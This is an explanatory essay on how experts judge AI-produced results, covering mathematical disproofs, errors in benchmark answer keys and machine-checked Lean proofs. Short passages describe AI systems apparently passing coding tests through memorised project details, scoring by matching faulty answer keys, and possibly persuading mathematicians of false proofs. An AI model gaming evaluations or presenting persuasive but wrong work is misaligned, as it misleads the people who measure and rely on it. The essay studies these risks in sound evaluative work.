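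Experts should demand less evidence as the work improves. If a field thinks accepting a wrong claim does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, it should accept a claim once the odds that it is correct are better than 10 to 1. When 1 percent of claims are correct, the odds start at 1 to 99, so the evidence must be more than 990 times as likely to appear if the claim is correct as if it is wrong. When half are correct, the evidence only has to be more than 10 times as likely. Experts who set their standard when 1 percent of claims were correct would then demand evidence 99 times as strong as they need.

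But experts have to know how often a system's claims are correct before they can adjust, and developers don't always provide that information. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) note in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that the company gave the computing cost per problem but didn't say how many problems it had attempted or how many attempts had failed.

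A better system may also make wrong claims that are harder to recognize. If half of 1,000 claims are correct but experts now accept 20 percent of the wrong ones, they accept 100 wrong claims along with 300 correct ones, so a quarter of what they accept is wrong, compared with 8 percent in the table. Relaxing the standard would be a mistake if the arguments had become more persuasive but no more reliable.

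### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly ever play in that position. One commentator, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move.

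The commentators who doubted AlphaGo's move 37 were relying on experience of games between people. They could correctly infer from it that no strong human player would choose the move, but it was poor evidence about whether the move was good. Their doubts did no harm, because the rules of Go determine the winner whatever commentators think. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that the move was good, though, since a strong player can win despite a bad move.

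### The unit distance conjecture

Mathematicians faced a more serious test in May 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that most experts believed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square, for instance, give four such pairs. Erdős showed that points in a suitably scaled square grid give at least

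$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent is always above 1, but it sinks toward 1 as the number of points grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent must sink toward 1 for every arrangement of points. The model found ever larger arrangements for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. The amount is small. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that the exponent can be 1.014, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) raises this to 1.0152 if Sawin's criterion applies as stated.

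On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a shorter, simpler version of the disproof, with comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had thought about the problem a little, but it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be finished. He was relieved to learn it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He would still have recommended the disproof to the Annals of Mathematics without hesitation.

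Experts who had expected the opposite result accepted this one almost at once, partly because the simplified proof was short. Victor Wang notes that it takes a few pages and requires only graduate-level number theory, and he thinks people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. It also uses familiar tools, replacing the ordinary whole numbers behind Erdős's grid with a sequence of larger and larger number systems that number theorists had already used for other purposes.

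The choice of judges probably mattered too. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he was soon convinced. Litt had little experience with the problem, and two of his coauthors, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, had never heard of it. They had the skills to check the proof and no long-held belief about the answer. Geometry specialists were more likely to hold that belief, and many of them would have needed help with the number theory.

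The case is less convincing as evidence that experts can judge work far beyond their own. Wood believes the same people would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier, for as long as they spent reading the AI's proof. Sawin simplified the argument after reading it, which takes more than following it. Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He suspects the list for this proof is fairly short, and it begins with "look for a counterexample."

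An experiment with another AI system gives this some support. After the announcement, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) gave the problem to a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access. In 15 rounds, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false when they ran the experiment.

Still, it is easy to call a proof obvious after reading it. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it often doesn't work out. Sawin explains that the more natural approach, using one fixed number system, gives Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests trying a growing sequence of them. Thomas Bloom thinks that to succeed, a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on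 the problem, try to disprove the conjecture despite Erdős's repeatedly stated belief that it was true, persist with other number systems and know the right theory. Few people would have met all four conditions.

Gowers expects AI soon to solve many problems whose solutions don't look easy in hindsight. Such solutions would test experts harder, because fewer of the ideas would be familiar. Wood worries more about wrong claims than about experts rejecting correct ones. She thinks it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find one, and that mathematicians aren't prepared for this.

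Acceptance was much slower for one of the ten results OpenAI published in August, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. A computer had checked its proof, but a critic disputed it within a day, and the argument was still going on four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi attribute the difference to the experts who had put the May proof into a form other people could read and judge. For the August results, OpenAI's records listed the reviewer as an AI agent. Two cases can't rule out other explanations, such as the Connes problem being technically harder. But if Kallel and El Louadi are right, settling the dispute required a specialist in von Neumann algebras who could also read Lean fluently and was willing to spend days on another organization's claim.

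## Errors in the test questions experts write

Experts who write a test for AI systems judge the answers in advance by writing an answer key, which a computer then uses to mark the test. A mistake in the key affects every system that takes the test, for as long as people use it. Several prominent tests, including FrontierMath, turned out to contain many errors.

### How experts wrote Humanity's Last Exam

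By 2024, leading AI models scored above 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of academic subjects that developers had long used to compare models. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI wanted a test that would remain useful for longer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, supplied 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short, exact answer.

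The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a coauthor of the paper.

Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on several of the best models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. If a model got the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer choices. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

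People with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then reviewed these questions, and the organizers and the most thorough reviewers picked the final set. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The rule is understandable, since spending an hour on each of 13,000 questions would have taken one person more than six years of full-time work. But it meant that for many questions, probably only the author had fully checked the answer.

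### How many of the answers are wrong

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, tried its agents on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found some of the official answers puzzling. It reviewed the answers with outside experts and its own software, and in July 2025 it reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 percent (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions. The Decoder's headline, *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading*, applied this figure to the whole exam, but FutureHouse had checked only chemistry and biology questions.

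The answer key for one question gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Laboratories have made only about five atoms of it, and chemists predict it would be a solid. Another question was about how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it. The key's answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the official standard as allowing an hour for vials and requiring immediate use for ampules.

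Other cases are less clear. According to the answer key, snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find a good source for this, but the question's author wrote that several papers had recorded it. Failing to find a supporting paper is weaker evidence of an error than finding one that contradicts the key. The organizers had also invited questions based on contributors' own experiments, whose answers outsiders would have trouble confirming in the literature.

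The organizers' own figures are lower. Phan and colleagues asked experts from leading American universities to check a sample of 200 questions, and let the question writers reply to objections. They then removed or revised questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on another 200. In this second sample, experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of the answers, with a margin of error of about five points either way. FutureHouse's report prompted a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18 percent.

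If one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, that 18 percent rises to 25 percent, close to the bottom of FutureHouse's range. Requiring a majority to object spares many sound questions that a single objection would flag, but it also lets many flawed ones through. Suppose three reviewers check a sound question, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting. At least one will object 27 percent of the time, but at least two will object only 3 percent of the time. If the question is flawed and each reviewer has a 50 percent chance of noticing, at least one will notice 87.5 percent of the time, but at least two will notice only half the time.

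More reviewers help mainly because one of them may know something the others don't. Phan and colleagues report several cases in which a reviewer confirmed an answer by finding a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. If the reviewers had simply voted, that reviewer's judgment would have counted no more than anyone else's.

### Why hard tests collect wrong answers

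Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that AI models failed. A model's correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is mistaken, so this filter also favors questions with errors in the key. The exam could therefore contain many wrong answers even if most of its contributors were careful.

Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give 50 of them wrong answer keys. They test the questions on a model that can solve 80 percent of the other 950, and keep only those it fails. The model fails 190 of the 950. It also appears to fail nearly all of the 50, because its answer won't match a wrong key unless it makes the same mistake as the experts. The experts keep about 240 questions, and about 21 percent of these have wrong keys, up from 5 percent of the original set.

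With a stronger model the result is worse. If it solves 95 percent of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 of them survive alongside the 50 bad ones, and about half of the test is wrong. In general, if a share *e* of the original keys is wrong and the model solves a share *s* of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the finished test is

$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

For only 5 percent of the answer keys to be wrong after filtering with the stronger model, the experts could make just one mistake in about every 380 questions they wrote. So as AI improves, experts who want to write questions it can't answer have to become far more accurate, on harder material.

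About 19 percent of attempted submissions to Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. If each attempt had been a separate question and reviewers had caught none of the errors, a 5.4 percent error rate among the original questions would have been enough to produce FutureHouse's 29 percent. But some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, which adds to the problem because a contributor who keeps changing a question until every model fails may stop at a version that contains a mistake.

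### What wrong keys do to scores

When 29 percent of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 71 percent, and weaker systems' scores fall by the same proportion. A system that can solve 60 percent of the questions with correct keys scores about 43 percent, and one that can solve 90 percent scores about 64. The two systems still rank in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 21.

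A system can score above 71 percent only by giving some answers that the key wrongly marks as correct. Near the top of a flawed test, a higher score can therefore be a bad sign, because the system may have learned which mistakes people tend to make or seen the key during training.

Wrong answer keys can also make a system look overconfident. Systems taking the exam also state how sure they are of each answer, and Phan and colleagues interpreted the large gap between confidence and accuracy as evidence that models make things up. This was largely fair to the models they tested, which scored below 14 percent and must have been wrong about most of the questions, but it is less fair to later models. When a team at the Chinese company Alibaba corrected part of the exam, a standard measure of this gap fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the corrected questions, so some of its apparent overconfidence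 had been justified confidence in correct answers.

### Correcting the exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) sorted all 2,500 questions into three groups. It accepted 668 as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, and explanations don't affect scoring, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

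Their results allow a rough estimate of how many revisions did affect scoring. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26 percent of that exam. Most other systems' scores lead to nearly the same figure.

All seven systems also scored higher on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52 percent on the corrected questions and 43 percent overall. This is expected if the filtering argument is right, because even an easy question can pass the filter when its key is wrong. But the gap could also arise because some of the uncertain questions in the rest of the exam may still have wrong keys, which would lower the overall scores. AI models also helped to find suspect questions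 and proposed some of the repairs, so the new answers may favor those that AI models tend to give. Two teams of experts proposed repairs independently and in-house experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The experts could judge the answers in some subjects much more often than in others. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they judged about 60 percent of the answers right and 37 percent wrong, and could not decide on the rest. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could not decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of such answers. The five-minute limit on reviewers does not explain this, because these experts had set out to audit the answer key.

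The exam now has several other versions. FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions it had checked, and the exam's organizers announced HLE-Rolling, which they plan to keep correcting. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. People correcting an answer key can also make mistakes, so each version needs an independent audit before anyone can know how many errors remain.

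### Other tests

Errors also occur in tests that nobody filtered against AI. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* cites an error rate as high as 5 percent in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In work published in 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions for a corrected version called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain an error, but they found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they examined, enough to make the test nearly useless in that subject.

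GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, was validated more carefully. Two other specialists tried to answer each question, and their answers matched the key 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they later recognized. Its makers then picked 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, on which both specialists had matched the key, or one had matched it and the other had made a clear mistake. LabIndex reports that Epoch AI estimates about 8 percent of these may still be invalid.

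That would limit a perfect system to about 92 percent, but the best system had reached 95 percent by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. Either fewer questions are invalid than estimated, or the systems are giving the wrong answers found in some faulty keys. Specialists themselves scored only about 81 percent on GPQA Diamond, so when they disagree with a key, they are often the ones who are wrong. If the test's makers had treated the specialists' score as the limit of what the test could measure, they would have dismissed real progress.

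FrontierMath's hardest problems had errors about as often as its easier ones. According to Epoch AI, the June revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers and removed 5, so about 43 percent had errors. In Tier 4, the research-level tier, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7, or 38 percent. Epoch AI removed more than a third of the faulty Tier 4 problems but only 4 percent of the faulty problems in the lower tiers, so errors at the research level may be harder to repair. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, no system could have scored above 62 percent on the original Tier 4 by answering correctly. The company blog Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose after the revision but the ranking of systems stayed similar.

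### Unclear questions and faulty grading

The answer key to an expert's question may be wrong, or the question may be so unclear that two answers are defensible. The expert may also have had the right answer in mind, but the grading program rejects it. Experts can fix a wrong key only by redoing the work, while better wording may be enough for an unclear question and better software for a grading error.

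Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faulty problems in January 2026. The grader for one had marked correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 as wrong, and the other had a faulty statement. Zhai and colleagues found that the types of error in Humanity's Last Exam vary by subject. In computer science, 95 percent of the faults in question wording were notation or formatting errors that changed the meaning, while in physics the most common wording fault was ambiguity.

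It can be hard to tell which kind of error a question contains. One exam question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer key gave slightly less than always, because chips introduce small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed this to always, which is what the theory implies. An engineer who ran the test might well get the original answer, so arguably the question was unclear and the original answer was not simply wrong.

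Other corrections are much easier to accept. In one mathematics question, the answer key gave a formula for the size of a certain space in every dimension. Reviewers worked out a few small cases and found that the formula failed, which took far less effort than deriving the correct one.

Faulty grading is a particular problem in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real projects. An AI system reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden automatic tests then check whether the change works. Three experts reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in August 2024.

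Progress slowed at around 80 percent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the systems or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

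| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task didn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the task didn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution fails if it calls the function something else. In another, the description covers one fault, but the tests check that three are fixed.

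The filtering problem applies here too, because the 82 flawed tasks came from those that o3 often failed. They make up 59 percent of that group but only 16 percent of the whole set, if the other 362 tasks are sound. A system that solved every sound task and no flawed ones would then score about 84 percent, and the best reported score in February was 80.9 percent. But some systems had passed tasks they should have failed, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

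OpenAI recommended another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4 percent of the set's 731 public tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. The best score had already reached 80.3 percent. If about 30 percent of tasks are broken, the system with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept incomplete solutions, so grading errors can raise scores as well as lower them.

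The audits described so far give very different figures, partly because they counted different things:

| Test | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Questions with errors | Up to 5% |
| MMLU | Questions with errors, estimated | 6.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions that may be invalid | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers that experts dispute | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | Answers that published research contradicts | 29% |
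| SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tasks | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The harder tests mostly have higher reported error rates, which fits the idea that experts make more mistakes near the limit of their ability and have fewer colleagues who can catch them. However, auditors of the newer tests also had better AI models to help find errors. MMLU might look worse if someone audited it the same way today, and filtering accounts for some of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam. The table therefore can't show how much difficulty alone raises the error rate.

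### When the AI was right and the experts were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a physics test in which some of these mistakes were caught before publication. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished calculations, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed something, such as the number of spacetime dimensions. The organizers asked for hard-to-guess numerical answers so that a computer could grade them.

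GPT-6 Astra matched the final answer key on 49 of the 50 problems. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but when the organizers went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer. Each uncorrected solution would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points.

The evidence that Astra was right is that specialists redid or repaired their own calculations and arrived at its answer. This evidence is strong if a specialist reworked the problem without looking at Astra's answer, because the two would be very unlikely to reach the same three-digit number by coincidence. It is weaker if the specialist started from Astra's reasoning, because both could share a mistaken assumption. Finding a definite error in the old solution, such as a lost factor of two, would be convincing either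 way.

Checking an answer key only where a system disagrees with it can raise that system's score but never lower it, because errors the system shares with the key go unnoticed. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Phan and colleagues avoided this bias by auditing random samples, though these cover only part of the exam. First Proof reduced the risk by having an expert referee each human solution before the test began.

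Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, and changed the answer key to accept each convention the systems had used. Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question, so even this failure is weak evidence that Astra made an error in physics.

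The specialists made calculation errors within their own specialties when writing the answer key, but once someone pointed out a discrepancy, they could find the error and were willing to admit it. This supports Christiano's view that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it, at least for calculations that take about a day. It also suggests that experts could write better keys if they saw a strong AI system's answers before settling on their own.

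Experts may also give way when they are right. The organizers did reject some AI answers, tracing several weaker systems' wrong answers to specific mistakes, such as using a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem. But in those cases Astra's answer matched the key. In the end, only one key was upheld against Astra's answer, which is too few to show how well specialists resist a strong system that is wrong. In its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI guarded against undue deference by having engineers form their own judgment before they saw the AI's analysis. A direct test would present specialists with persuasive wrong answers to questions whose keys are correct and count how often they abandon the keys.

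## What machine-checked proofs still ask of experts

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the judging. It avoids two common failures of human judges, who can be swayed by a persuasive argument or get tired during a long one. But people still have to make sure that it is checking the right claim.

### What the kernel checks

To have a computer check a proof in Lean, someone first writes the claim as a formal statement, then writes the proof, mostly in short commands such as "simplify." Lean expands these commands into a complete record of logical steps. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks that every step in the record follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems. A working kernel rejects any record with a bad step, even if the commands contain bugs or the AI system chose them by guessing.

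In one example, a talk called *Lean* defines a number *n* as odd if some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = 2*k* + 1, so a proof that 3 is odd must supply *k*. The proof on the slide supplies 2, and the kernel rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A proof with *k* = 1 would pass.

The kernel takes definitions as given. If someone mistakenly defined an odd number as *n* = 2*k* + 2, it would accept a proof that 4 is odd. It also treats important and trivial theorems alike. A kernel settles only whether a proof is valid. Kallel and El Louadi therefore separate that question from two others: whether the formal statement means what the informal one means, and whether the result matters.

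Careful teams also make mistakes in their statements. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from Thomas Hales's project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales showed that spheres can fill at most this share of a ball of radius *r*:

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{18}} + \frac{c}{r}$$

The first term, about 74 percent, is the density of a grocer's stack of oranges, and the second allows for effects at the edge. In 2017 a mathematician named Scharf pointed out that Hales's version lets *c* differ from one packing to another, while the intended statement needs a single *c* for all packings. The conjecture still follows, because in either version the second term vanishes as the ball grows. But the kernel could not have detected the difference, since both versions are well-formed statements.

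### Buzzard's four questions

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 12, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. They are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid or relies on a bug in Lean's kernel.

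Buzzard illustrates a bad match with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed and false. Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If the statement covered only positive numbers and exponents divisible by 4, it would be a theorem that Fermat proved in the 1600s, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

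A Lean expert can usually judge a statement quickly if it uses definitions from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that specialists have checked. When Mathlib lacks the definitions, the job can be enormous. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines just to state. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those 5,600 lines carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

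A checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence against some errors in its definitions. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, so if a faulty definition left out one of the sporadic groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem could not be proved. The proof does not protect against a definition of "simple group" that is too narrow, because a list that has to cover fewer groups is easier to complete.

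Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He made no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

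Code that compiles may still prove something other than the advertised theorem. Lean lets programmers introduce new notation, so a line deep inside a large library may not mean what it appears to mean. Tools such as Comparator address this by taking the statement from a separate short file and checking that the library proves exactly that statement.

Bugs in the kernel are rare, but they can undermine everything else. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The disproof had no gaps but exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof on July 28 to a short derivation of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and the developers released a fix an hour after the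 report.

Since then, the developers have made such bugs much harder to exploit. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that can recheck any proof. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory contains none. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, and the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. A version in a second programming language, con-ron, reduces that risk, because both versions would have to fail in the same way. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in all. Breitner, who supervised Claude in writing con-leche, has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. A faulty statement is now probably a much greater risk than a faulty kernel.

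### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

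On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Fukui, it consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Nick Katz got through about 33 pages of Wiles's proof in a summer. At that pace, refereeing the written versions would take 7,500 people a summer each.

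The checking took about a day and involved no referees. Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, listed the axioms behind the final theorems and ran an independent kernel on the proof. Volunteers wrote a short file stating the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche and con-ron, accepted a copy of the proof with no running code. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria and expressed "full confidence" in it.

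Nobody had yet written out the full argument for human readers. The proof has since become much shorter. Fukui describes a November 25 rewrite with 112,827 lines, about 1/154 as many as the original. There is also a 265-page guide to the argument, but it derives the central inequality from thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

The checkers could work this fast partly because they did not have to argue about the statement, which Mathlib had contained for years. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number *s*,

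$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the trivial zeros. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's definition produces an accidental one at 1. An early version of the statement lacked the condition. Buzzard and a colleague, Ellenberg, noticed that if the accidental value were 0, the function would appear to have a zero off the line, making the formal hypothesis false even if the real one is true. Two other mathematicians, Loeffler and Stoll, showed that the value is about −0.98, but the current version still excludes 1.

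Finding this problem required people who knew both number theory and Lean's treatment of undefined values. They did the work before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have chosen a convenient wording, even by accident. Fukui calls them the theorem's effective referees and argues that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the person who proves it also wrote it.

Part of Alpöge's release does need that scrutiny. The release also proves a more general hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that deal with primes in regular sequences, such as those ending in 7. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release supplied its own three statements about these functions. Two of them depend on a strict inequality that limits the claim to zeros whose real part is greater than 0. Including 0 would make the claim false, because some of these functions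 have a column of zeros there. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statements, though they are only a few lines long.

Experts can also test a statement through its consequences. Sutherland connected the theorem to inequalities about ordinary whole numbers, using formal proofs that these are equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. One of them, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, holds for every whole number *n* from 1 upward:

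$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$$

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H_n* is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 12, the divisors 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 add up to 28, and the right side of the inequality is about 28.3. Far more people can judge whether a formal version of the inequality is right than can judge a statement about zeros of a complex function.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no tool can ever certify that a formal statement matches an informal question. A tool could compare the statement only with another formal version of the question, and someone would then have to judge that version. The process does always end in human judgment, but mathematicians can sometimes make that judgment easier, as with Lagarias's inequality.

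### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

When OpenAI published a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture on August 1, Mathlib had no formal statement of the conjecture. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any infinite group, and different groups can have the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that has both Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity, and infinite conjugacy classes. The second property roughly means that every element except the identity has infinitely many counterparts in the group.

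OpenAI's formal statement of the counterexample is 223 lines long and contains 22 definitions of its own, including both properties and the algebra. Within a day, a critique appeared whose author claimed to have traced the whole proof and found that OpenAI's groups lack infinite conjugacy classes. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted it, and commentators found an apparent mistake in the critique's group theory. The text also looked machine-generated, and the institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. The critique's odd origin doesn't make its mathematical objection wrong, and Kallel and El Louadi don't take a side.

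However, Kallel and El Louadi's own description of the formal statement counts heavily against their critique. They report that the statement includes the condition on conjugacy classes and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups satisfy the condition, and the critique can be right only if the kernel accepted a false step. That was less far-fetched than usual, since Lean's developers had fixed the Collatz bug only four days before the release, but a second kernel had rechecked the proof. Kallel and El Louadi leave it to experts to judge whether certain lemmas apply to OpenAI's groups, although a kernel can settle that kind of question.

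Errors are more likely in the other definitions. For instance, OpenAI's version of property (T) tests a group only against representations up to a certain size, where a representation is a way for the group to act on a space. Kallel and El Louadi list this as something an expert must check. The size limit appears harmless, because any representation of a countable group that violates the property contains a piece that also violates it and is small enough for the definition to cover. An expert could settle this in minutes, but there are 22 definitions, and no kernel can identify which of them need attention.

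Kallel and El Louadi claim that after four weeks, no qualified specialist had publicly read the 223 lines and explained what they mean. A paper relevant to this claim, Zhou's *ICC Property (T) Groups without W\*-Superrigidity* (2026), appeared the same month and disproves Connes's conjecture with a different pair of groups. Zhou had a draft by July 27, five days before OpenAI's announcement. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found most of the construction, and Lean checked selected parts. Zhou revised and checked the material and takes responsibility for it. One colleague read the manuscript carefully, and others commented on it, including Cyril Houdayer, who had formulated a narrower version of the conjecture.

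The paper also explains the idea behind both counterexamples in terms people can follow. Each group combines a commutative group with a second group that acts on it. The algebra keeps the commutative part only as a probability space, without the rule for adding its elements, so two different groups can have the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic pair, only one group has elements of order four, which first return to the identity after four steps, so the groups are different.

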